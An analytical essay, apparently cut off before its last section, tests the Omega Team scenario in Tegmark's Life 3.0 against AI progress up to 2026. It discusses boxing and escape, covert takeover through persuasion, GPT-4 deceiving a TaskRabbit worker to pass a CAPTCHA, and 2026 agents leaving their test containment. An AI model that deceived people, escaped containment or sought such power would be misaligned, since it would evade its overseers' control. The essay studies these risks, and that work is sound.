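# The Omega Team story in Max Tegmark's Life 3.0, judged as a forecast of AI development

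## The story and what it would mean for it to come true

"The Tale of the Omega Team" is the short story that opens Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book about the long-term future of artificial intelligence. Tegmark is a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. In the story, a secret group inside an AI company, the Omega Team or "the Omegas", builds an AI called Prometheus, makes a fortune with it and ends up running the world. OpenAI released ChatGPT five years after the book came out, and a few writers have since compared the story with real events.

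### The plot and its timetable

The Omegas' company makes its money from ordinary commercial AI. Their colleagues regard them as dreamers, decades away from building a general AI, and the Omegas deliberately maintain that impression. They know their plan is dangerous, but they go ahead because they believe someone less idealistic will otherwise build a general AI first. Their AI, Prometheus, still lags far behind people in many areas, such as social skills, but the team has worked hard to make it good at one task, programming AI systems. They hope to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, and so on. They expect the resulting AI to be able to teach itself everything else.

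The Omega Team first earns money on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's online marketplace where people earn small sums for short tasks such as transcription. The table takes its dates and figures from the prelude (Tegmark, 2017).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, 9 a.m. | The Omegas launch Prometheus, which is slightly worse than they are at programming AI systems but vastly faster |
| Friday, 10 a.m. | Prometheus completes version 2.0, its first redesign of itself, still below human level |
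| Friday, 2 p.m. | Version 5.0 far exceeds the team's performance benchmarks |
| Friday, nightfall | Version 10.0 goes to work on MTurk, where it can do about half of the task categories acceptably |
| Sunday night | The Omegas watch the first film, an animated fantasy-comedy that used up most of that day's $1 million MTurk profit |
| The next Friday | Their media site opens with three series of three episodes each |
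| Within a month | Revenue reaches $10 million a day |
| After two months | The site overtakes Netflix |
| After three months | Revenue passes $100 million a day |
| Within a year | The Omegas add free news channels around the world, which lose money on purpose |
| Within two years | Their engineers build better computer hardware than anyone has known, and keep it for Prometheus |
| After about two years | The news channels turn from winning trust to political persuasion |
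| Later, no date | An organisation under the Omegas' control becomes a de facto world government |

Tegmark gives unusually exact figures for the Omegas' early earnings. Each dollar they spend on renting Amazon's computers brings in more than two from MTurk, and customers pay after about eight hours. Capital that doubles every eight hours grows eightfold in a day, or about 9% an hour. Tegmark does not give the starting sum, but Friday evening to Sunday evening leaves time for six doublings, a factor of 64, so roughly $20,000 would have been enough to reach a profit of $1 million a day. The Omegas stop at that level because earning more would draw attention.

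The Omegas' fear of their own machine shapes what they do next at least as much as profit does. They practise boxing, which means confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through narrow, supervised outputs. Prometheus runs on computers with no internet connection. The programs it writes for MTurk run inside a stripped-down simulated computer that wipes its memory after every job. For a transcription job, this computer takes in one audio file and puts out one text. Computer games look like a fast way to make $10 billion, but a game needs full access to the player's machine, and the team's cybersecurity specialist persuades the others that Prometheus might escape that way. Films seem safe, so the Omegas start a media company and invent suppliers in remote towns to explain where the films come from.

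The story gives fewer figures from this point. The Omegas hire scientists and engineers at several sites and give them research reports that Prometheus wrote, pretending that colleagues elsewhere did the work. Companies they secretly own sell new batteries, solar panels, drugs and robots. Their news channels first gain the public's trust and then build support for seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts in government social services, cuts in military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. The hidden aim is to weaken every existing centre of power. Parties that adopt the slogans win landslide elections, and the Humanitarian Alliance, a charity funded by the Omegas' businesses, takes over so many public services that its budget dwarfs those of all governments combined. In a later chapter, Tegmark says the whole takeover took "many years" and admits that he doesn't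 know what the Omegas wanted the world for.

### Good's argument and Hanson's UberTool

The Omegas based their strategy on an argument the British mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965, which Tegmark quotes in the story. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

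Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that can design a better one might make it only slightly better, or take a long time over each round, and the series may slow down if every improvement is harder to find than the last. Tegmark discusses this in chapter 4 using two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: optimization power, roughly the amount of good work that goes into making AI smarter, and recalcitrance, the difficulty of making progress. Once the AI does most of the work itself, optimization power will almost certainly grow fast, but recalcitrance could rise or fall. The story also begins with a weaker machine than Good's. At nine o'clock on Friday, Prometheus is worse than its makers at the one skill they have trained it for, and makes up the difference only by being faster.

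In a blog post of 12 November 2008, nine years before the book, the economist Robin Hanson imagined a firm much like the Omegas', called UberTool Corp. The post is the opening chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects the dispute that followed. In Hanson's terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Sometimes these relations form a loop, and a set of tools improves together quickly for a while. UberTool plans to push such a set through round after round of mutual improvement. It would sell perhaps a few minor patents and keep everything important to itself until its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers what would convince them, as venture capitalists, that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

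Hanson's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in San Francisco. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist debating Hanson, put more weight on how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

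The Omegas closely resemble UberTool, except that they sell to the public from the first night, which matters when comparing them with real firms. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, his review of *Life 3.0* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson repeats the old complaint that leading teams have usually had only modest leads.

### How far Tegmark meant it as a forecast

A scenario forecast is a detailed story of how the future might go. Readers can judge it by how closely its steps, order, pace and actors match events. Tegmark's story fits that description only loosely. It has no date or probability, and Tegmark ends the prelude by asking whether "something remotely like the Omega story" could occur and, if so, whether readers would want it to.

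In a footnote to the launch scene, Tegmark says he assumed the economy and technology of the day "for simplicity", although most researchers guessed that human-level general AI was at least decades away. The story is therefore set in a world like that of 2017 but doesn't predict that its events would happen then, so the fact that no Prometheus appeared soon afterwards doesn't make it wrong. Tegmark comes closer to a prediction when he adds that the plan should become even easier if the digital economy keeps growing and people can order more and more services online with no questions asked. The magazine excerpt, Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man* (2017), includes the asterisk but not the footnote.

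Chapter 4 returns to the story to criticize it. Tegmark places it at the fastest and most dramatic end of the range and recommends studying such scenarios "not because they're necessarily the most likely", but because people should take precautions unless they can show that these scenarios are extremely unlikely. He grants that state surveillance, even with 2017 technology, would make so large a project hard to hide, and imagines armed agents seizing Prometheus for a government, or for a rival posing as a government. He also thinks it far from certain that the Omegas would keep control, and tells other versions in which Prometheus breaks out.

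Under the heading "Slow Takeoff and Multipolar Scenarios", Tegmark identified the two assumptions the plot depends on. One is a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within hours, days or weeks. The other is a single-actor outcome, which he calls "unipolar", in which one group or system gains decisive power over all others. Well-known researchers disagreed about both assumptions, and he concluded that "we simply don't know yet".

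The section called "What Will Actually Happen?" begins with much the same answer. Tegmark does report some guesses about when human-level AI will arrive. About half of the AI experts at a conference in Puerto Rico expected it by 2055, and at a second meeting two years later that year had moved up to 2047. These guesses don't address whether an Omega Team would follow.

Tegmark is more definite about what a takeoff within days would require. The AI has to be cheaper than the people it replaces. If an hour of human-level work cost $1 million in computing, the company would keep paying human programmers to improve the AI. The improvements also have to come mainly from software, which a machine can write in seconds or hours, because new hardware may take months or years. The Omegas meet this second condition because they have far more computing power than their poor early software can use, and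 a copy of much of the web that Prometheus can learn from as soon as it is able. These conditions are more useful to a later reader than the plot, because they can be checked before a system like Prometheus exists.

Tegmark objects to asking only what will happen, arguing that people will decide what to build. But his case for taking the story seriously depends on nobody being able to rule it out, and nine years of events are relevant to whether anyone can.

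### The comparisons so far

Published comparisons are few and informal. Mathias Sundin's, from 2023, is an opinion piece. Alan D. Thompson, who writes a newsletter on AI, reprinted most of the story in *AGI achieved internally* (October 2023), with buttons that replace the Omega Team with OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and Prometheus with a future GPT-7 or Gemini 5. In notes between the paragraphs, Thompson points to real events. Beside the Omegas' film night, for example, he mentions computer-generated episodes of *The Flintstones* and *South Park* from earlier that year.

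This is a useful collection of parallels, but it doesn't show whether the episodes were any good or whether anyone would have paid for them. Thompson records some mismatches, for example that many 2023 models had web access while Prometheus had none, but he draws no conclusion from them. He also cuts much of the material on persuasion and elections, so the last third of the plot gets little attention.

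The most recent of the three, Tom Johnson's *Review of Max Tegmark's 'Life 3.0'*, was published on 17 May 2026 and grew out of a book club. Johnson, a technical writer, finds the book somewhat dated but its main questions still relevant. He compares the Omega story with the one that opens Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and sees in both an AI takeover that follows a subtle economic path nobody would expect. In this comparison he is describing how such stories work, and he draws little on events since 2017.

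None of the three scores the story systematically. Without a fixed standard, readers will find whichever parallels or differences they look for.

### Five tests

A plot this detailed is almost bound to fail as a whole. If it had ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance of all ten would be about 11%. It is fairer to take the main steps one at a time and ask the same five questions of each:

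- Capability: can AI do what Prometheus does at this step, and do it as well?
- Method: did developers get there in the Omegas' way, for instance with a boxed AI that redesigns itself, or with programs hiding behind false accounts?
- Order: did the step come where the story places it, after piecework and before politics, say?
- Pace: how long did it take, counting from the step before? Because of the footnote, intervals matter here and calendar years do not.
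- Actor: did one secret group do it, without serious rivals, or did many do it in view of one another?

The answers can differ because a step in the story combines a claim about software with several claims about the world around it. Suppose, as Tegmark does, that several companies had programs able to do MTurk tasks. The story would be right about capability, but competition would drive the price of the tasks down to almost nothing, and no company would earn the windfall that paid for the Omegas' first film. He adds that the same holds for their other quick profits, all of which depended on a monopoly. Being wrong about the actor at one step can therefore remove the money for the next, even if the technology works as he described.

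The five are also not fully independent. Following Bostrom, Tegmark argues that a fast takeoff makes it easier for a single actor to end up in control, because nobody else has time to copy the technology, whereas a rise lasting decades would let other companies catch up. If events turn out much slower than the story, one should also expect rivals, so counting the slower pace and the rivals as separate errors would be too harsh on the story.

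## A secret team and a weekend of self-improvement

Everything the Omegas do later depends on Prometheus improving itself on the first Friday. It starts out slightly worse than its makers at programming AI systems, but it does the equivalent of thousands of person-years of work in the time they take to drink a Red Bull. By nightfall it has redesigned itself nine times, at intervals of about an hour. The intervals hardly shorten during the day, so the acceleration the Omegas notice must come from each version improving more than the last.

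Even version 10.0 is a specialist. For each kind of MTurk task it can handle, it writes a separate small program that does only that task. On Sunday morning it is still bad at making films, and it improves by watching a few hundred of them, taking about a minute for a two-hour film. Prometheus therefore first becomes very good at building AI, and then uses that skill and its stored data to learn everything else.

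### What the reviewers doubted

In his review on Overcoming Bias, Hanson took Tegmark to believe in a single, simple, undiscovered algorithm that would raise a computer's general intelligence without improving its skill at particular tasks. The computer could then learn almost any task from modest data and hardware. Hanson objected that people don't learn this way. Students mostly learn specific skills, and they struggle to apply even what they learned in a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. He also saw no reason why one small team should find such an algorithm and keep it secret. The closest precedent he could think of was when humans first became able to talk, reason and copy one another, and they needed roughly a million years to take over.

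Hanson wrote that Prometheus manages without vast amounts of hardware, which is a little unfair to the story, since Tegmark gives it long rows of racks in a vast room and a copy of much of the web. On learning, the record since then is mixed. Large language models learn first from general text and can then do many tasks they weren't individually trained for, which is closer to Tegmark's picture than to Hanson's. But Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the acceleration after 2024 coincided with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Developers train these models by trial and reward, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch warned that other tasks may not have sped up in the same way. To that extent, ability still depends on practice at the task, as Hanson expected.

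Leonardo Impett, reviewing the book in New Left Review, complained that Tegmark "has no time for the computer engineer's practical difficulties" and treats the laws of physics as the only limit. Impett added that many researchers would doubt whether a machine without a body could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter. Models that learned largely from text now do a great deal of skilled work, which counts against that doubt.

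The complaint about engineering has held up better. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described its own use of AI in *When AI builds itself*. In one example, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs because of a single obscure debugging flag. An engineer gave the problem to Claude, which found the flag in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two or three days. Tegmark did skip practical difficulties like this one, which the Omegas never face on their Friday, but AI can now deal with some of them.

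### How much AI research AI now does

In early 2025, a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it was making them faster (METR, 2025). A year later, METR had data suggesting that newer models speed developers up, but its trial method no longer gave reliable figures (METR, 2026).

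Anthropic has published the most detail about its own work. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to Anthropic's codebase before the company released the programming tool Claude Code in February 2025. By May 2026 the share was above 80%, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the real gain, because the figure is based on lines of code, regardless of quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much as they would have without AI.

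Thomas Kwa of METR has examined what can be inferred about research from the eightfold increase in code. If work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise the output of code only up to a limit. One reader of Kwa's post calculated that if engineers had spent half their time on other work, even instant coding would at most double their output. Eight times as much code therefore suggests either that AI also sped up the other work, or that engineers now produce code they would once have thought not worth writing. Anthropic reports that both have happened to some extent.

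The gains are easier to interpret on narrower tasks. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The task is close to the one skill that the Omegas trained Prometheus in, except that people set the goal and the measure of success in advance.

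Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on an open research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

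These measures cover tasks and people, but the story is about how fast the AI itself improves. The best evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on eleven weeks' work, access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the numbers. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on an index of benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other versions of the analysis give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also reports that AI cannot yet, fully on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

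Epoch's public index shows a similar trend over a longer period. Epoch AI calculates that the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the reasoning step. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November. That was five points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at the 14-point rate. But high scores don't yet make a model reliable at real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

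### Hours in the story, months in the labs

In five hours, Prometheus goes from being slightly less capable than its makers to far exceeding the benchmarks they set. Anthropic took fifteen months just to go from AI writing a few per cent of its code to more than 80%, and its staff still choose the research problems.

Experiments explain much of the difference. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, sets out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve about two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour, but also computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple formula in which the two matter equally, so that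 progress grows with the square root of labour:

rate of progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by four to nine times to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast with the same computing power. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

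The same formula gives a rough check on Tegmark's account of the Omegas' Friday. A thousand person-years of work in the first hour, at 2,000 working hours a year, equals the output of two million people. If there are twenty Omegas, Prometheus multiplies their labour by 100,000, which speeds up progress by the square root of that, or about 316 times. The five hours up to version 5.0 would then contain about 1,580 of the team's normal working hours, or a little over nine months of progress. The true figure could be much higher, because nobody has tested the formula over such a range and Prometheus gets better at the work as the day goes on. But if the leap Tegmark describes would normally take the team many years, we have to assume that Prometheus finds most of its improvements by thinking and needs few experiments.

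Progress in the labs may still become much faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of progress. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic allows that the trend could flatten, or that chips and electricity could run short, but thinks this unlikely.

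Even the fastest of these extrapolations gives a timescale of months, while Prometheus takes a day. That counts against the story's pace, but it does not rule out a fast takeoff, because Tegmark's takeoff starts from an AI that can do nearly all the work of AI research, and no lab has reported one. The record does contradict the story's sudden start. The Omegas sell nothing until Prometheus has redesigned itself, whereas the real labs sold chatbots and programming tools first and then used improved versions of them in their own research, so the public could see the speedup in research coming.

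### Rivals, secrets and the government

In 2023, Sundin objected that the labs building advanced AI work in the open and compete with one another, while the Omegas work alone and in secret. He thought this undermined Tegmark's warnings.

He was right about competition, and still is. The record on Epoch's index has passed from one lab to another twelve times since GPT-4 set it in March 2023, according to Globaia, which charts Epoch's data. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Some are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In November 2026, the news site The Record covered a report by two US congressional committee chairs that named Airbnb and DoorDash among the companies using them.

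Whether a lab seven months behind can still compete depends on how fast AI improves. At the pace of recent years, it is a serious competitor. In the story, the Omegas overtake Netflix in two months, and a rival even a week behind would have faced a far stronger Prometheus. Sundin's point about competition is therefore strongest if takeoff is slow.

Sundin's point about openness is weaker, because the labs are open about their goals but keep much of the detail private. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI racing in public to automate AI research, and Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The Omegas' colleagues, by contrast, think the team are decades from their goal. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information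 "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Sundin offered openness and competition together as reassurance, but competition was Anthropic's reason for the redactions.

The labs also have better models than the public can use. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the recent acceleration is visible only if unreleased models are counted. Some restrictions are for safety. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations have to apply for Mythos. Outsiders therefore know that a project exists and roughly how well it is going, but they can't check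 the most important evidence.

The US government can see more of what AI companies are building than any state does in the story. The Omegas fear that a powerful state would shut them down or steal their code, and they succeed because no state finds out. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as de facto licensing. Officials with access before release still wouldn't see every model a lab uses internally. But a company with an AI like Prometheus could hardly count on the government leaving it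 alone for two years, which makes the Omegas' route to power much less plausible than it was in 2017.

Tegmark's wider warning may still hold. Rivals and governments make it harder for a single group to gain power over everyone else, but competition may make people more likely to lose control of the AI, which is another danger in *Life 3.0*. Tegmark made this argument in April 2023 in a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, part of which circulates as *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*. He believed that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, wanted to slow down once the technology became frightening, but that commercial pressure pushed them to go faster than they were comfortable with. He was "very confident" that they would lose control of human-level AI if they built it very soon out of systems that nobody understood.

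Events in 2026 fit that description fairly well. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic urged an industry-wide pause in June while preparing to sell its shares to the public. In November, the company released a more capable model. Competition also gives some protection against loss of control, since rivals and outside evaluators can find faults that a secret team would miss. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Sundin's argument is therefore evidence against the Omegas' secret takeover, but it doesn't settle the question of control.

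### Boxing

To keep Prometheus offline, the Omegas give up the market for computer games and the market for other software, which is worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Sundin counted the offline box as a match with ChatGPT, which could not browse the web at first. The resemblance was slight even then, because Prometheus sends its messages only to a computer the Omegas control, whereas anybody with an account could ask ChatGPT for a program and run it on their own machine. OpenAI had limited what its model could look up, but the Omegas worry mostly about what gets out. By October 2023, when Thompson annotated the story, many models had web access. Thompson found a closer parallel in GPT-4's data-analysis tool, which ran each conversation inside its own simulated computer, much as the Omegas run their MTurk programs.

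Tegmark had already given up on the comparison. He told Fridman that safety researchers had long considered it especially dangerous to connect an AI to the internet or to teach it to write code, which is the first step towards recursive self-improvement. Developers had by then done both. He also retold Yudkowsky's joke about the people who used to mock him for worrying because, they said, developers would obviously keep a strong AI in a box and study it. He added that an AI in need of more hardware could rent it in the cloud and pay with the services it provides. This is the Omegas' MTurk scheme, except that the AI itself is the cloud customer.

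The labs' reasons are mostly commercial. An agent is of little use if it can't reach the user's files, email or the web, and a company that boxed its models as tightly as the Omegas do would lose customers to one that didn't. The Omegas can be this cautious because they have no rivals, so this mismatch follows partly from the one about competition. It also makes the story optimistic about precautions, even though Tegmark wrote it as a warning. In a variant in chapter 4, Prometheus escapes despite all the precautions. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that during tests some of their agents had left the environments meant to contain them, and METR investigated the OpenAI case.

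## Earning money from online tasks, films and inventions

By Friday night the Omegas have a capable AI, Prometheus, but they can't ask their company's finance chief for large sums without explaining why. They turn to MTurk because its customers see only the finished task, so good work doesn't reveal that an AI did it. Prometheus writes programs to do these tasks, and they run on rented Amazon servers under thousands of fake identities.

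### The sums behind the MTurk scheme

The Omegas' money doubles every eight hours, so $18,000 on Friday evening becomes $144,000 by Saturday evening and $1.15 million by Sunday evening. The second day's gain of about $1 million matches the profit Tegmark gives for that Sunday. At the same rate the Omegas would have almost $38 billion by the next Friday, so they were bound to run out of tasks.

In the story they reach that limit at about $1 million a day, which is far too high for the real MTurk. If every dollar returns two, a profit of $1 million requires sales of about $2 million. In a World Bank study published by the Rockefeller Foundation (2015), industry experts put the combined revenue of MTurk and its main competitor, CrowdFlower, at about $120 million a year, or $330,000 a day. The study's forecast for the whole market for such small tasks was $400 million in 2016, or about $1.1 million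 a day. For MTurk alone, Panos Ipeirotis, a business professor at New York University, gave an estimate of between $10 million and $150 million a year, reported in Guarino's *How Many Full-Time Mechanical Turks Work for Amazon?*

The number of tasks is just as implausible. Pew Research Center found that most MTurk tasks paid ten cents or less, and at ten cents each the Omegas would have to complete 20 million a day. Ipeirotis's earlier paper, *Analyzing the Amazon Mechanical Turk Marketplace*, reports a total of 6.7 million tasks over sixteen months. That count came from hourly records of the site's listings, which missed short-lived tasks, and it included a task only once if several workers did it.

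If the Omegas had captured half of MTurk at the top of Ipeirotis's range, they would have taken in about $200,000 a day and kept $100,000. Their first film used up most of $1 million, so they would have had to save for about ten days instead of one. The plan could still have worked, but it would have taken longer than the story's weekend.

Slow payment would delay the Omega Team further. MTurk customers had up to 30 days to approve a task, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Many no doubt paid sooner, but even if the average wait were three days, six doublings would take eighteen days instead of two.

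The false accounts are harder to excuse. *Employer Expectations, Peer Effects and Productivity* (2010), which reports field experiments on hired online workers, says that MTurk allowed each worker one account, required a bank account number and used technical and legal means to enforce the limit. Amazon's *FAQs* later had sections on identity verification for workers in the United States and abroad. The Omegas would have needed thousands of bank accounts in invented names, and they set up the scheme in the months before Prometheus could help much. Workers on a forum that Guarino quotes agreed that nobody could earn more than about $20,000 a year on MTurk, or $55 a day. At that rate, sales of $2 million a day would take about 36,000 accounts, which would have looked odd because all of them would have been earning as much as the most successful real workers.

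### Piecework after ChatGPT

Thompson compares this step with a 2023 safety test of GPT-4. GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. Like Prometheus, GPT-4 pretended to be human, but it did so to get a person to work for it rather than to get paid work. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether GPT-4 could have earned a living. If anything, it is evidence against the story, since GPT-4 needed human help with the kind of check that thousands of false accounts would have to pass.

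Nobody can try the Omegas' scheme on MTurk now, because Amazon closed it permanently on 30 September 2026. Amazon gave no specific reason, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), which adds that AI was taking over some of the simple data tasks MTurk had relied on people to do. In 2018 Amazon had tried to turn the site into a tool for labelling AI training data, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. AI alone may not explain the closure, but the Omegas' profit depends on customers who pay human prices for work a machine can do, and those customers disappear once they can use the machine themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of one of the company's 2026 models, lists filling in online forms and updating customer records among the tasks the model can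 do.

Larger freelance jobs are a better test of what AI can still earn. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of real projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects have a median price of $200 and a median working time of 11.5 hours, and human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's to decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

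When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, dates that update to July, before the release of Fable 5.2. Some of the gain comes from better test conditions. The evaluators gave the newer models a second agent to criticize their drafts, and let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, up from $30 in the original tests.

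The average project is worth about $633, so at a 15.8% success rate each attempt would earn about $100, assuming that the successful projects are typical in price. An agent that spent its full $150 limit on every attempt would lose a third of its money, while one that spent only $50 would earn two dollars for every dollar spent, as Prometheus does in the story. Most attempts cost less than the limit, so the true return may well be positive. However, about five in six clients would receive work they couldn't use, so the agent would soon run out of clients.

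Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such benchmarks wouldn't mean that AI could automate whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. This is a good reason for caution about employment in general, but it matters less here because the Omegas are looking for self-contained tasks.

Thompson also mentions a test that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed in July 2023. An AI would get $100,000 and a few months to make $1 million by selling online. The Omegas' money grows tenfold in about 27 hours, but it isn't clear that Prometheus would pass, because people set up its accounts and, later, buy its advertising and hire staff. Suleyman's test is more demanding than the Remote Labor Index in one important way, because the AI has to find customers as well as satisfy them.

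### Who gained from cheaper work

Upwork has moved some way towards the collapse in prices that Tegmark expected if several companies had such AI. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the types of work most exposed to language models. In that work, freelancers' education, job history and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rate became more useful.

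The smallest jobs have declined most. Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). The number of entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year. The market as a whole shrank by 19.1%, so AI displacing beginners does not explain all of that fall. Contracts for generative AI and creative work grew by 90% in a year, but the average income from each fell by 13%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork from November 2026, is more positive, reporting that projects involving AI have larger budgets and take more hours. Both companies have an interest in that finding, but it is compatible with the other figures if clients now do the small jobs themselves and pay people for more complicated ones.

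Tegmark therefore seems to have been right that AI would make cheap online work even cheaper. But no hidden supplier collected the savings, much of which went to clients, who can now get a translation or a product description from a chatbot instead of hiring someone.

### Films without film-makers

Films were the Omegas' second choice. They had expected a computer game to turn $1 million into $250 million in about a week, doubling their money every day, but rejected games for fear that Prometheus would escape. Films make money more slowly at first. The first episode of each series is free and the others cost 49 cents, so a customer could buy all three opening series for $2.94. To take in $100 million a day three months later, the Omegas would have to sell more than 200 million episodes every day, even at full price. Prometheus can produce new series at almost no cost, but sales are limited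 by the time people have to watch them.

The examples that Thompson collected in 2023 are much more modest. Microsoft's *Flintstones* episode and Fable Studios' *South Park* episode both used familiar characters and settings, whereas all the Omegas' series are new. For the story's multilingual programmes, Thompson cites an AI dubbing service from ElevenLabs. It translated voices, while Prometheus also changes the characters' mouth movements and gives its Italian speakers Italian gestures. Thompson's own series with GPT-3, Leta AI, had 5 million views over 67 episodes, or about 75,000 per episode. That is a respectable audience for an experiment, but we can't infer sales from view counts.

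The Remote Labor Index includes a small test of the same skill. One client wanted an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds for a tree-care company, and supplied the voiceover. The Center for AI Safety found that newer models produced smoother animation that matched the sound better. It showed Fable 5's work on this project and two others, and concluded that a client would not accept any of the three as finished. Scale Labs found that earlier agents sometimes cut videos short or changed the design of a house from one view to the next, although they did better with sound effects and logos. Such faults would be much harder to avoid in a 45-minute episode with a plot.

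The comparison is not entirely fair to the models. Fable 5 had at most a day and $150, while the Omegas spent nearly $1 million on their first film. The test also requires the AI to work alone, as Prometheus does. A director who uses AI for some shots and discards the bad ones can get good results from a model that would fail this test. Using AI this way would make films cheaper, but it wouldn't give one company the Omegas' advantage, because established studios can buy the same tools.

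### Selling the AI itself

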